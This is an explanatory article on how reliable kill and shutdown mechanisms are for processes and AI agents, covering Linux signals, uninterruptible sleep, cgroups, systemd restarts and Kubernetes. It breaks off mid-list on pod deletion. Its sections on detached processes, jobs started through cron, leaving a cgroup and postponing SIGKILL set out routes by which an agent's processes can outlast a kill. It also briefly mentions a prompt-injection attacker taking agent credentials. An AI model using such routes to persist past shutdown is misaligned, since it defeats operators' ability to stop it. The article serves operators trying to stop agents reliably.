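# Reliability of Shutdown Mechanisms for Software Systems and AI

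## What is running when a program or an AI model runs?

A shutdown mechanism is a way to stop software that is running. Examples include the close button of a window, the kill command of an operating system, the timer that resets a frozen machine, and the switch on the power supply. The reliability of such a mechanism depends on whether it still works when the software is faulty or malicious, and on what continues afterwards. Programs write files, send messages and start other programs, and much of this outlasts them. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a mail account or a command line, do the same things over many steps, often with nobody watching each one.

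### Program and process

A program is a file on a disk that contains instructions and perhaps some fixed data. It does nothing until it is run. When a user double-clicks its icon, the operating system copies the instructions into memory, sets aside more memory for the program to work in, and starts a processor at the first instruction. This running instance of the program is called a process. *The Abstraction* (Arpaci-Dusseau, 2008), a textbook chapter, describes a process by its parts: the memory it can address, the files it has open, and the contents of the processor's registers, small stores inside the chip. One register holds the position of the next instruction.

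One file can produce many processes. *Introduction to Operating Systems* (Arpaci-Dusseau, 2008) shows this with a small program that prints a letter every second, forever. When a user starts it four times, with the letters A to D, it runs as four processes, numbered 7353 to 7356, and the letters come out mixed together. Ending process 7354 would stop the Bs, but the other three processes would keep printing, and the file would still be on the disk, where anyone could start it again.

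All four processes in that example share a single processor. The kernel, the part of the operating system that allots processor time, memory and devices, makes this possible. It lets one process run for a moment, saves its registers, loads those of another process, and later returns to the first. A textbook from Green Tea Press notes that most operating systems can interrupt a running process at almost any time, and that programmers rarely have to think about it. The kernel also gives each process its own memory, separate from that of other processes. A process has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel keeps a record of what is open. In xv6, a small teaching system that Arpaci-Dusseau uses as an illustration, the record for each process holds its number, its memory, its open files, the parent process that started it, and whether it has been killed.

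A process therefore computes only when the kernel gives it a processor, which is why the kernel can end it. Kibo School's *An Operating System "process"* explains that once a process has ended, the kernel can give its memory to other processes. This clean-up affects only what the kernel itself allotted.

### Asking a program to end, and ending it

A user can try to end a process by sending it a stop request. The program's own code determines what happens next. A word processor may save the open document, close its connections and exit. It may also open a dialogue box and wait for an answer that never comes, or get stuck in a loop and never reach the code that handles the request.

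In a forced kill, a lower layer terminates the program without running any of the program's code. The kernel can do this, and so can a person who unplugs the machine, which also stops the kernel. On Linux, the usual stop request is the signal SIGTERM, which a program can catch or ignore. The forced kill is SIGKILL, which no program can catch, block or ignore, according to the Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*.

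A forced kill is more dependable than a termination request because it works whether or not the process responds, but it prevents the word processor from saving the document. Administrators usually try the request first, and the Bash tutorial *Signals* calls this common sense.

### A letter that outlasts the mail program

If someone forcibly kills a mail program one second after it hands over a message, whether the message arrives depends on the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, the rules mail programs and servers use to exchange mail. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) sets out these rules.

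The mail program opens a connection to a server, identifies itself, and gives the sender's address and then the address of each recipient. It then sends the command DATA, the text of the letter, and a line containing only a full stop. The server processes what it has received and replies with the code "250 OK". In *SMTP*, Bernstein describes the purpose of the exchange as a transfer of responsibility. The duty to deliver the letter, or to tell the sender that delivery failed, passes from the mail program to the server.

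While the program is still sending the letter, it can cancel by sending a reset command, which makes the server discard the addresses and the text. A forced kill at this stage has much the same result, because the connection breaks and the server must cancel the unfinished transaction. After the server's "250 OK", neither a reset command nor a broken connection cancels the letter. In Klensin's words, the server "takes full responsibility for the message", and it must not lose the letter merely because its machine later crashes.

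The kill therefore ends the process but does not stop the message, which a server already holds. If that server is a relay, it connects to the next server and passes the message on in the same way. If delivery later fails, the server holding the message emails a notice to the sender's address, even though the process that sent the message no longer exists.

The letter in the recipient's mailbox is an effect, a change outside the process that persists when the process ends. A file saved to disk and a bank transfer are also effects. The server's acceptance of the letter is the commit point, the moment after which the program that started an action can no longer withdraw it by itself. Whoever runs the mail server may still be able to delete the letter from the queue, and the sender can write again to apologise, but both remedies need somebody other than the process that has ended.

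There is also a short gap between when the program sends the final full stop and when it receives the server's reply. If the program is killed in that gap, the sender's computer has no record of whether the server accepted the letter. Klensin requires servers to keep the gap short because a sender that gives up waiting may send the letter again, and the recipient then gets it twice.

Three questions about the killed mail program have separate answers.

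- Has the process ended? Yes, and the kernel can confirm it.
- Can it or its helpers start again? Very likely, since the program file is still on the disk and the computer may open it at the next login.
- Can anything it began still change the world? Yes. The letter is on its way, and the recipient may act on it.

A mechanism can be excellent at the first of these and do nothing for the third.

### The parts of an AI system

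An AI system has more parts than a mail program. They often run on several machines, and several organisations may control them.

The bottom layer is the weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with access can copy them like any other file. vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, part of the documentation for a widely used program that runs language models, gives the example of a model with 405 billion weights, which take up roughly 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Like a program file, weights on a disk do nothing by themselves, and they need another program to use them.

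That program is the inference server, which loads the weights and computes the model's output for incoming requests. It does the heavy arithmetic on accelerator chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). The model in the example is too big for one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the server spreads it over 16 of them, with about 50 gigabytes on each. vLLM splits the work among several processes. One receives requests over the network and sends back the answers, and another, the engine core, schedules the work. Each GPU also has its own worker process, which loads that chip's share of the weights and does the calculation. A machine with four GPUs therefore runs six processes. A setup with eight GPUs, arranged in four groups that serve requests in parallel, runs 17.

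All of these are ordinary processes. A kernel gives them processor time and memory and can kill them. Killing all six on the four-GPU machine ends the model's computation there, but the weights file stays on the disk, and any copies on other machines are unaffected.

An inference server by itself takes in a request and returns output. To get a task done over many steps, developers add a harness, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the tool calls in the model's output, and keeps the transcript. A tool can be a command line, a web search or a connection to somebody's calendar. Many tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a program act on a service. An agent is a model working on a task over many steps with a harness, tools and credentials. Usage varies, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses "agent" and "harness" for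 the same program. The agent's tools reach services outside it, such as mail servers, banks and code repositories, each with its own operators and its own rules about what a client can undo.

### One request, program by program

Bolin describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It runs on the user's own computer and sends its requests to an inference service over the network. In his example the user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", the README being a text file that introduces a software project. The work then goes back and forth roughly like this:

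| Step | Program at work | What it does | Change outside the programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | Combines its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's sentence, and sends them off with a credential | None |
| 2 | Inference server | Computes a reply that contains a tool call: display the README | None |
| 3 | Harness, and a new process that it starts | Runs the command and collects the text of the file | None |
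| 4 | Harness | Sends the whole history again, now with the text of the file | None |
| 5 | Inference server | Computes a reply with a command that writes the diagram into the file | None |
| 6 | Harness, and another new process | Runs the command | The README on the disk is different |
| 7 | Inference server, then harness | Computes a closing message; displays it to the user | None |

Only step 6 makes a lasting change to the project, and the inference server is not directly involved in it. The server produced text, which the harness acted on by starting a process on the user's computer. If the command had sent an e-mail, step 6 would have ended with a mail server replying "250 OK", and neither the harness nor the model could have recalled the message.

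Not every tool runs this way. Bolin lists some that the inference service provides, such as web search, and others that belong to separate programs the user has connected. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. The sandbox does not cover the separately connected programs, which have to enforce their own limits. To know what an agent can still do after a kill, someone would need to know where each of its tools runs.

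The effect of a kill also depends on which process it hits, so asking whether an agent's process has ended is useful only if the question specifies which one. Codex sends the full history with every request, so the inference server doesn't need to keep the conversation between requests. If the server is killed halfway through step 5, the user loses a reply, but the harness still has the transcript and could continue the task with any other service that offers the same interface. If the harness is killed instead, it sends no further requests for this task, and the inference server continues with other people's work. Any change that a command has already made to the README stays.

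Some providers run the harness as well as the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one such service, which separates the session (a log of everything that has happened), the harness, and the sandbox in which the model's code runs. In an earlier version, all three shared one container (a sealed-off environment for running programs), and when the container failed, the session was lost. Now, when a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. When a sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, and if the model retries the call, a new sandbox can replace the old one.

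This is an improvement for customers with long tasks. It also means that force-killing the harness alone may not end the agent, because the log survives and a successor can resume from it. To stop such an agent for good, an operator would also have to close the session.

Credentials again need separate treatment. In the earlier version, these tokens sat in the same container as code the model had written, so an attacker who planted instructions in the model's input might have obtained them. Anthropic warns that the attacker could then have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work. The company has since changed the design so that the sandbox never has access to the tokens. For many tools, a vault holds the tokens. When a tool call comes in, a go-between program fetches the right token and contacts the outside service, so the harness never handles it. Killing the harness or the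 sandbox therefore does not affect the tokens in the vault, and a token normally stays valid until it expires or the service that issued it revokes it.

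## How does an operating system kill a process, and when does the kill fail?

On Linux and other Unix systems, users and programs end a process by asking the kernel to send it a signal, a numbered notice that carries little besides its number. The stop request SIGTERM is number 15, and the forced kill SIGKILL is number 9. In the earlier example of four processes printing letters, the command "kill 7354" would send SIGTERM to the process that prints Bs, and "kill -9 7354" would send it SIGKILL. The kernel also sends signals on its own, such as when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to use.

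### How a program can respond to a signal

Each signal has a default action, which applies unless the program specifies a different one. The Linux man-pages list five: terminate the process, terminate it and save a copy of its memory for debugging, pause it, resume it if it is paused, and ignore the signal. SIGTERM and SIGKILL both terminate by default, so either one ends a simple program such as the letter printer.

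A program can change its response to most signals, and this response is called the signal's disposition. The program can tell the kernel to ignore the signal or to run a handler, which is a function in the program, when the signal arrives. A word processor could use a handler to save the open document.

Whenever a process is about to return from kernel code to its own code, the kernel checks for waiting signals. If a waiting signal has a handler, the kernel saves the processor's registers and starts the process at the beginning of the handler. When the handler returns, the kernel restores the registers and the program continues where it left off. The kernel keeps no record that a handler is running and treats it like the rest of the program's code, so it sets no time limit. A SIGTERM handler can take an hour, get stuck, or return without ending the program.

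A program can also block a signal, in which case the kernel marks the signal as pending and delivers it when the program lifts the block. Programs do this for short periods when an interruption would cause trouble, such as midway through updating a list, but nothing forces them to lift the block. Standard signals such as SIGTERM do not queue, so if a user sends SIGTERM five times during the block, the kernel delivers it only once.

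Many programs run several threads, which are separate lines of execution that share memory. A signal's disposition applies to the whole process, but each thread has its own list of blocked signals. When someone sends SIGTERM to the process, the kernel delivers it to any one thread that does not block it.

Sometimes a program fails to respond to SIGTERM because of the program that started it. A new process inherits its parent's settings for which signals to block and ignore, and it keeps them even when it loads a different program. On Linux, an administrator can check this before sending a signal by reading the file /proc/7354/status, which shows the signals that process 7354 blocks, ignores and catches.

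The kernel rejects any attempt by a program to ignore or handle SIGKILL or SIGSTOP, and if a program asks to block them, the kernel ignores that part of the request. SIGSTOP pauses a process until it receives SIGCONT. Raymond Chen (2004), a Microsoft developer, explained why Windows has an equivalent rule for forced kills. If a program could run its own code in response to a forced kill, its developer could make it unkillable by having that code run forever. Users would then ask for a stronger kill, and the same problem would recur.

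SIGSTOP lets an operator pause a process and examine it. The paused process keeps its memory, open files and network connections. It also keeps its locks, so other programs may have to wait for it. If the operator then sends SIGTERM, the signal stays pending until the process resumes, whereas SIGKILL ends a paused process immediately.

### A SIGKILL from start to finish

When a user types "kill -9 7354", the kernel and the programs around it go through these steps:

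1. The kill command calls a kernel function, also named kill(), with the number of the process and the number of the signal.
2. The kernel looks up process 7354. If there is no such process, it returns the error ESRCH. If there is one, the kernel checks whether the sender may signal it, and returns the error EPERM if not.
3. The kernel records the SIGKILL as pending for every thread of the process and marks the whole process as exiting.
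4. It then gets the threads moving. If a thread is running on another processor, the kernel interrupts that processor. If a thread is asleep, perhaps waiting for data from the network, the kernel wakes it, provided that its kind of sleep allows this.
5. Before a thread can return to the program's own code, the kernel finds the pending SIGKILL and sends the thread into its exit routine. The routine releases the memory, closes the files and assigns any child processes to a new parent.
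6. What remains is a zombie, an entry in the kernel's list of processes that holds little more than the process number and the reason for the exit.
7. The kernel notifies the parent process with the signal SIGCHLD. The parent calls a function named wait() and learns that signal 9 ended its child. The kernel then deletes the entry, and the number 7354 becomes free for another process.

The call to kill() returns after step 4, so success means that the kernel has accepted the signal, but the process may still exist. When a user signals a whole group of processes with one call, success means only that the kernel delivered the signal to at least one of them, according to the Linux man-pages' *kill(2)*.

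None of these steps runs the program's own code, so an endless loop or malicious code in the program does not block the kill. But step 4 depends on kernel code, and a forced kill most often gets stuck there.

### Uninterruptible sleep

When a process asks the kernel for something that is not ready yet, such as a block of data from a disk, the kernel puts it to sleep. LWN's *TASK_KILLABLE*, a 2008 article from a news site for Linux developers, describes two traditional kinds of sleep. In an interruptible sleep, the process wakes when the event it is waiting for occurs or when it receives a signal that it does not block. In an uninterruptible sleep, signals have no effect, and the process wakes only when that event occurs. The ps command, which lists processes, marks this state with the letter D.

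Most such sleeps are too short to notice. But if a disk fails or a file server disappears, the event the process is waiting for may never occur. A SIGKILL then stays pending, and the process stays in the list. According to LWN's article, the only remedy is usually to restart the machine.

Kernel developers keep state D despite this drawback partly because hardware may still be using a process's memory. Chris Down's *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes* lists transfers between devices and memory among the most common causes of state D. To read from a disk, the kernel gives the disk's controller an address in main memory, and the controller copies the data there without involving the processor. If the kernel freed that memory halfway through and gave it to another process, the controller would keep writing to it. The kernel therefore keeps the process and its memory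 until the hardware reports that the transfer is finished.

The kernel also has to protect its own records. A reader of LWN's article asked why the kernel could not simply take a stuck process out of its queues and free its memory. In LWN's *Comments on "TASK_KILLABLE"*, another reader, nix, replied that such a process usually holds a lock, probably because it has only half finished changing some data. Other processes may share that data, which could be the kernel's record of a file with changes not yet written to disk. If the kernel removed the process and kept the lock, every other process that needed the record would wait forever, but if it released the lock, those processes would get a broken record. Undoing the change would take special clean-up code for every point at which a process might stop, and nix doubted that anyone could write all of it correctly.

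Linux also keeps uninterruptible sleep because many programs depend on reads and writes of ordinary files finishing in full, even if a signal arrives in the middle. When some Linux developers suggested abolishing uninterruptible sleep in 2002, Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected the idea in *Re: manipulating sigmask from filesystems and drivers* (2002). He pointed out that Unix systems had completed such reads and writes for thirty years. If a read returns less data than one of these programs asked for, the program concludes that it has reached the end of the file. If a write is cut short, the program may conclude that the disk is full, or lose the rest of the data.

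When many processes depend on the same device, one failure can block them all. *Uninterruptible Sleep*, a blog post by a former engineer at the review site Yelp, describes how the company moved its images to cheap file servers that its web servers reached through NFS, a common protocol for sharing files over a network. Sometimes a file server locked up. Within a minute or two, every process that answered web requests had tried to use it and was stuck in state D, and the whole site was down until the engineers rebooted everything. They eventually stopped using NFS. The post adds that strace, a tool for finding out what a process is doing, can also hang when used on a process in this state.

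A process in state D (uninterruptible sleep) does not run its program's code. Once a SIGKILL is pending, the process will never run that code again, because the kernel will send it to the exit routine as soon as the sleep ends. The operation it is waiting for may still finish, so data it was writing to a file may reach the disk. Until the sleep ends, the process keeps its memory, files and locks, which can stop a replacement from starting.

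### Sleeps that a fatal signal can end

Instead of abolishing uninterruptible sleep, Torvalds proposed adding a kind of sleep that only deadly signals would end. The kernel normally has to complete a read, but it can abandon the read if a signal is about to kill the process, because no code will ever receive the incomplete data.

Torvalds was less certain about allowing a kill during a write than during a read. Unlike an incomplete read, which disappears with the process, an incomplete write leaves a truncated record in a file that other programs can see. He leaned towards allowing the kill anyway, because an administrator who kills a process wants it to stop immediately, but he called this open to discussion.

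The idea took more than five years to reach the Linux kernel. *TASK_KILLABLE*, an article for IBM (Kumar, 2008), traces it to a 2002 problem with the driver for OpenAFS, a network file system. Matthew Wilcox, who wrote the code, described it in his own *TASK_KILLABLE* (Wilcox, 2007) as a way to deliver "only fatal signals to tasks which are otherwise waiting uninterruptibly". Linux 2.6.25, released in April 2008, included it under the name TASK_KILLABLE.

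A killable sleep depends on a flag on the sleeping thread. Wilcox's patch *Add TASK_WAKEKILL* changed the routine that wakes threads for a signal, so that a fatal signal also wakes any thread with this flag. To start a killable sleep, kernel code calls a special version of the usual waiting function, which returns zero if the wait ended normally and an error if a fatal signal arrived. After an error, the kernel code must undo whatever it had started, release its locks and return. The process then exits as usual.

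Any signal can end such a sleep, not only SIGKILL, if its default action is to terminate the process and the program has no handler for it. Down demonstrates this with a short program that enters state D by calling vfork(), which makes a process wait for its child. An ordinary "kill", which sends SIGTERM, terminates the program immediately. A process in state D may therefore still be killable, so it is worth trying the kill before restarting the machine.

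TASK_KILLABLE solved only part of the problem, because developers have to convert each waiting point in the kernel separately and write clean-up code for it. *TASK_KILLABLE version 2* (Wilcox, 2007) quotes a report from Bob Bell, who tested an early version in September 2007 with an NFS server that had gone down. Bell could kill a process that was reading a file, but SIGKILL still had no effect on a process waiting for confirmation that its writes had reached the server. When Wilcox (2008) asked Torvalds to include the code, in *Pull request*, he mentioned that a lot more work was pending. In July 2008, LWN counted fewer than ten places in the kernel that used the new sleep, and none was in a device driver, although processes often get stuck there.

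Killable sleeps have become much more common since then. Down searched the source code of a recent kernel for the names of the killable functions and found 539 matching lines. That count includes definitions as well as uses, so it overstates the number of killable sleeps, but they are clearly no longer rare. Down also shows that the command fsfreeze can still cause an unkillable sleep. It suspends changes to a file system so that an administrator can take a consistent snapshot of the disk. A process that tries to modify the frozen file system sleeps until somebody lifts the freeze, and not even SIGKILL can end the sleep sooner.

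An operator faced with an unkillable process can try to trigger the event it is waiting for, such as by repairing the file server or lifting the freeze. If that fails, the operator usually has to restart the machine. Software that stops services automatically has the same problem. If a process remains after SIGKILL and a further wait, systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems, marks the service as failed and leaves the decision to the operator. Down considers restarting the machine automatically too risky as a general rule, because it can destroy unsaved state and hide the faulty driver. Starting a replacement alongside the stuck process may also be unsafe, since the old process still holds its resources.

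### When the process is already dead, protected or someone else's

A zombie is a process that has ended but keeps its entry in the process table because its parent has not yet called wait(). It has no memory and no code left to run, but it can look as if it survived the kill, because ps still lists it, with the letter Z, and another SIGKILL changes nothing. Some scripts check whether a process is gone by sending it signal 0, which delivers nothing and only tests whether the process exists and whether the sender may signal it. A zombie passes that test, so the script wrongly reports that the kill failed.

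If a bug keeps a parent from calling wait(), an administrator can remove the zombie by ending the parent. The kernel then assigns the zombie to another process, which collects it. This is normally process 1, the first program the system starts. A single zombie is harmless, but each one occupies a process number. A program that leaves thousands of them behind can use up all the available numbers, which prevents new processes from starting.

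Missing permission is easier to recognise because kill() returns an error. An ordinary user can signal only processes that run under the same user account. The administrator's account normally has a privilege called CAP_KILL, which lifts this restriction. An operator with an ordinary account therefore cannot kill an AI agent's harness that runs under another account, and may discover this only in an emergency.

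Process 1 has special protection, even from the administrator. To prevent anyone from bringing down the whole system by accident, the kernel delivers a signal to process 1 only if process 1 has installed a handler for that signal. No program can install a handler for SIGKILL, so SIGKILL has no effect on process 1. The first process inside a container counts as process 1 there, and other processes in the container cannot kill it, but an administrator outside the container can.

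One dangerous failure is killing the wrong process, which can happen because the kernel has a limited supply of process numbers and reuses them. Suppose a script stores the number 7354 and sends SIGKILL to it an hour later. If the original process has ended, 7354 may belong to a backup program, in which case the kernel kills the backup and reports success. The script can check the process's name first, but the kernel could reassign the number between the check and the kill, so checking only makes the error less likely.

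On Linux, a program can avoid signaling the wrong process by using a pidfd, a reference to one particular process that does not depend on its number. Linux 5.1 added the function for sending a signal through a pidfd. If the process has ended, the call fails with the error ESRCH, even if another process now has the old number, according to the Linux man-pages' *pidfd_send_signal(2)*. The sender can also use the pidfd to confirm that a kill has worked, by asking the kernel to notify it when the process terminates instead of repeatedly checking the list of processes.

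The function pidfd_open(), available since Linux 5.3, obtains a pidfd from a process number, but the kernel could already have reassigned that number to another process. A parent can usually avoid this problem with its own children because the kernel does not reuse a child's number until a process collects the zombie. The Linux man-pages' *pidfd_open(2)* lists some exceptions, such as a parent that has told the kernel to ignore SIGCHLD and so leaves no zombies to collect. In those cases, the parent should request the pidfd when it creates the child.

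### Forced termination on Windows

The Windows counterpart to SIGKILL is the function TerminateProcess. According to Microsoft's *TerminateProcess function (processthreadsapi.h)*, a process cannot prevent its own termination. The caller needs a handle with the right to terminate the process. Like a pidfd, a handle refers to the process itself, so a reused process ID causes no confusion. The function asks Windows to cancel the process's pending I/O and returns without waiting for the process to end. A faulty device driver can delay the end indefinitely, much as on Linux. Microsoft's *PRB*, an old support note, explains that the process remains until the driver releases its threads, even though the program's own code has stopped running. To be sure that the process has ended, the caller has to wait on the handle.

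### What the kernel cleans up and what it leaves behind

Because the exit routine reclaims only what the kernel allotted, much of what the process created remains.

| Item | What happens after a forced kill |
|---|---|
| The process's private memory | The kernel frees it, including any data that the program had not yet saved |
| Open files and network connections | The kernel closes them |
| Locks on files | The kernel releases most of them |
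| Files that the process wrote | They stay, including temporary files |
| Named shared memory | It stays until a program deletes it or the machine restarts |
| Data already handed over for sending | The kernel usually continues to send it |
| Child processes | They usually continue under a new parent |

A file lock can outlast the killed process that held it, and the next program to start may be waiting for that lock. Linux has several types of file lock. The kernel releases one type when the process exits, because the lock belongs to the process. Another type belongs to the open file. If the killed process had passed that file on to a child process, the lock remains in force until the child closes the file or exits.

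Instead of using the kernel's locks, some programs create a file, often with a name ending in ".lock", to show other programs that they are running. The kernel treats it as an ordinary file, so it remains after the process is killed. The next program may find the file and refuse to start until someone deletes it, unless the program checks whether the process that created it still exists.

Processes can also share a region of memory and keep locks inside it. If a process dies while holding such a lock, the others may wait indefinitely. Developers can prevent this on Linux by using a robust lock. The kernel marks the lock when its owner dies, so the next process to take it can detect that the data it protects may be incomplete.

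Shared memory can outlast every process that used it. Programs that divide their work among several processes often use it to pass data. A program creates a region under a name so that other programs can find it, and the region exists until some program removes the name and no process uses the region. If an operator kills all the processes at once, none of them can remove the name, and the region continues to take up memory. On Linux these regions usually appear as files in /dev/shm, where an administrator can find and delete them.

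Data that a process has written to a file may not have reached the disk when the process dies. The kernel first holds the data in its own memory and copies it to the disk some seconds later. A SIGKILL does not interrupt this copying, so the data is normally safe unless the machine loses power or the kernel crashes first. The kernel has no way to detect whether the program had finished writing, so the file may be complete or may break off in the middle of a record.

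When a program sends data over an ordinary internet connection, the kernel similarly copies the data into a buffer and reports that the call succeeded, though the data may not have left the machine yet. If somebody then kills the process, the kernel closes the connection in the background. It continues to send what is in the buffer and, for a while, resends any parts that get lost. There are exceptions, such as when the program has not read all the data that arrived from the other computer. In that case, Linux breaks off the connection and discards whatever it has not yet sent.

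A kill can therefore come too late for the mail program described earlier, even before the server has replied. Suppose the program has just handed the end of the letter, including the line with the full stop, to the kernel. A SIGKILL one millisecond later ends the program, but the kernel still sends the remaining lines to the mail server, which may accept the letter and reply "250 OK". If it does, the commit point falls after the process has died. To stop the delivery, an operator would also have to block the connection, for example with a firewall rule, before the last of the data leaves the machine.

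## Why do parts of a killed service keep running or start again?

A service such as a website or an AI agent's harness usually consists of several processes, and a SIGKILL sent to one ends only that one. The others may keep running, and a supervisor, which is software that starts and monitors other programs, may restart the killed one. On a single Linux machine the supervisor is usually systemd, while organisations that run containers on many machines often use Kubernetes.

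### Children that outlive their parent

Suppose a coding agent's harness starts a shell to carry out a tool call, and the shell starts a web server for a test. If an administrator sends SIGKILL to the harness, the kernel ends the harness, assigns the shell to a new parent, and leaves the shell and the web server running. The server continues to answer requests, and the shell may go on to the next command in its script.

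Unix systems deliberately let a child process keep running after its parent dies, so a user can start a long calculation from a shell, log out, and collect the result the next day. On Linux, a child process can have the kernel send it a signal when its parent dies, but few programs do this, and the child's own children do not inherit the setting.

The kernel can also signal several processes together. Every process belongs to a process group, and a new process starts in its parent's group. When a user presses Ctrl-C in a terminal, the kernel sends SIGINT to every process in the terminal's foreground group. An administrator can send any signal to a group by putting a minus sign before the group's number in the `kill` command, so `kill -9 -- -7354` sends SIGKILL to every process in group 7354.

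A program can leave its group without special permission. It calls setpgid() to start a new group, or setsid() to start a new session, which is a set of groups that normally share a terminal. Background services have traditionally detached themselves like this:

1. The program starts a child and exits, so the child gets a new parent, normally process 1.
2. The child calls setsid(), which gives it a new session and a new group and disconnects it from the terminal.
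3. Often the child starts another child and exits too, so that the remaining process cannot acquire a terminal again by accident.

After this, neither the parent process ID nor the group ID in the process list identifies the original program. Interactive shells also put each background job in its own group, so a process can end up outside the original program's group without anyone intending to hide it.

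An administrator could write a script that lists all descendants of process 7354 and kills them one by one. The script would miss any process that had already detached itself and any child process started after the script made its list.

### Killing every member at once

Linux can keep track of all these processes with control groups, or cgroups. A cgroup is a set of processes whose use of memory, processor time and other resources the kernel can measure and limit. Cgroups form a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one of them. A new process starts in the cgroup of the process that created it (Heo, 2015, *Control Group v2*). Calling setsid() or getting a new parent doesn't change its cgroup, so a detached web server stays in the same cgroup as the harness.

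An administrator can kill a cgroup by writing 1 to the cgroup.kill file in its directory. The kernel then sends SIGKILL to every process in that cgroup and in all the cgroups below it. It also kills processes that start in these cgroups, or move out of them, while the kill is under way. Brauner, a kernel developer, submitted the documentation for this file in April 2021, and Linux 5.14 included the feature later that year. On the four-GPU machine described earlier, one write to cgroup.kill could end all six processes of the inference server if they share a cgroup.

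The administrator can then check the file cgroup.events. Its "populated" entry is 1 while the cgroup or any of its descendants contains a live process, and 0 otherwise. Programs can ask the kernel to notify them when the entry changes. Zombies do not count as live, so this check avoids the false alarm that signal 0 gives. A process in uninterruptible sleep does count and can keep the entry at 1 indefinitely.

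A program needs permission to leave its cgroup. Heo explains that an ordinary user's program can move a process only if it has write access to the membership files of both the destination cgroup and the nearest cgroup containing the old and new ones. Most programs lack this access, but a program with administrator rights can move itself out.

A program can also start work outside its cgroup through another service. If an agent uses its command line to schedule a job with cron, the standard Linux scheduler, cron creates the process, so the job starts outside the harness's cgroup. Killing that cgroup does not affect the job, so an operator has to look for such jobs separately.

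Containers usually add a PID namespace, which gives a group of processes its own numbering, starting at 1. When process 1 ends, the kernel sends SIGKILL to all the others in the namespace and prevents new ones from starting there. A process cannot move itself out of its PID namespace, even by calling setsid(). An administrator outside the container can therefore end every process in it by killing its process 1.

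The Windows counterpart is the job object. A program creates a job and assigns a process to it, and the children of that process normally join it too. The function TerminateJobObject ends all the members. The creator can also set the job to end its members automatically when the last handle to it closes, so that they do not keep running after the program that manages them exits. Children can stay out of the job if its creator has allowed processes to break away. A process that a program starts through Windows Management Instrumentation also stays out by default, because this system service creates the process from outside the job, as cron does on Linux.

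### How systemd stops a service

For each service, systemd reads a configuration file that gives the command to start and various settings, and it puts the service's processes in a cgroup. When an administrator types "systemctl stop harness", systemd goes through the following steps under its default settings:

1. It runs any stop commands in the configuration file, for instance one that asks the program to finish its current request.
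2. It sends SIGTERM to all the processes remaining in the service's cgroup, and then SIGCONT, so that paused processes can respond too.
3. It waits for the time set in TimeoutStopSec.
4. It sends SIGKILL to every process that is still there.

The KillMode setting determines which processes get these signals. With the default value, "control-group", systemd signals every process in the cgroup. With "mixed", it sends SIGTERM only to the main process, then SIGKILL to any processes that remain once the main process has exited or the timeout expires. This suits a program that shuts down its own helpers in a particular order. With "process", systemd signals only the main process, and with "none" it runs the stop commands and kills nothing. The systemd manual advises against both "process" and "none" because they can leave processes running after systemd considers the service stopped.

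By default, systemd normally waits 90 seconds after sending SIGTERM before it sends SIGKILL, though administrators and Linux distributions can change this limit. Borzenkov (2023), in *Under what condition would systemd not restart a target service*, quotes a user whose program caught SIGTERM to shut down cleanly. The program was in a long sleep and took more than 90 seconds to respond, so systemd sent SIGKILL, which stopped the program as intended but prevented the clean shutdown.

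Two settings can remove that limit. If an administrator sets TimeoutStopSec to "infinity", systemd waits indefinitely for the program to exit. If the configuration file marks a service as Type=notify, meaning that it reports its status to systemd, the service can send a message to extend its stop time and can keep extending it by repeating the message within each new interval. This is useful for a database that needs ten minutes to write its data to disk, but a faulty or malicious service could use it to postpone the SIGKILL indefinitely. An administrator who does not want to wait can order the stop and then use "systemctl kill" to send SIGKILL to the service's processes immediately.

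### Why a kill can trigger a restart

When the main process of a service ends, systemd looks at how it ended and at the setting Restart. The default is "no". For services that run for a long time, the manual recommends "on-failure", which restarts the service after a crash but not after a normal exit. A SIGKILL from someone other than systemd counts as a failure, and so does a kill by the kernel when memory runs out. Death from SIGTERM counts as a clean exit. The results for three of the seven possible settings are as follows:

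| What happens to the main process | Restart=no | Restart=on-failure | Restart=always |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exits normally, with code 0 | Stays down | Stays down | Restarts |
| Someone sends it SIGTERM, and it has no handler | Stays down | Stays down | Restarts |
| Someone sends it SIGTERM, and its handler exits with an error code | Stays down | Restarts | Restarts |
| Someone sends it SIGKILL | Stays down | Restarts | Restarts |
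| An administrator runs "systemctl stop" | Stays down | Stays down | Stays down |

Suppose the harness runs with "on-failure", and an administrator types "kill -9 7354". The kernel ends the process and notifies systemd, its parent. systemd stops the other processes in the cgroup, waits 100 milliseconds by default, and starts the harness again with a new process ID. If the administrator checks the process list a second later, they will see a process with the same name and may think the kill failed.

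Because "systemctl stop" sends the request through systemd, systemd treats the stop as intentional and does not restart the service. According to the systemd manual, this holds for every value of Restart. However, Strauss (2015), in *Auto-restart gets in the way of explicit stop requests*, observed that when a service did not respond to SIGTERM and systemd had to use SIGKILL, systemd sometimes treated this as a failure and restarted the service. This contradicts the current manual, but checking that the service is still down after a stop takes little effort.

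Administrators can prevent a restart after an external SIGKILL by listing the signal under RestartPreventExitStatus. systemd also limits how often a service may start, by default to five times in ten seconds, so a service that crashes immediately each time eventually stays down.

Even after an administrator stops a service, something else may start it again. Many services start whenever the machine boots. Others start on a timer, or when a connection arrives at a network port that systemd listens on for them. A stopped service may also start because another service depends on it. The command "systemctl disable" prevents a service from starting at boot, and "systemctl mask" prevents it from starting at all until somebody unmasks it. Neither command stops a service that is already running, so an administrator who wants a service to stay down has to both stop it and mask it.

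### Deleting a Kubernetes pod

Kubernetes starts and restarts containers on a group of machines, called nodes. Its smallest unit is the pod, one or more containers that run together on the same node. On each node, a program called the kubelet starts and stops the containers. The control plane, which usually runs on separate machines, determines which pods should run and on which nodes. It includes the API server, which all the other parts use to read and change the pods' records.

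Suppose an administrator deletes a pod with the command "kubectl delete pod". Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes what follows:

1. The API server does not remove the pod's record yet. It adds a deletion time and a grace period, 30 seconds by default. The kubectl command now shows the pod as "Terminating".
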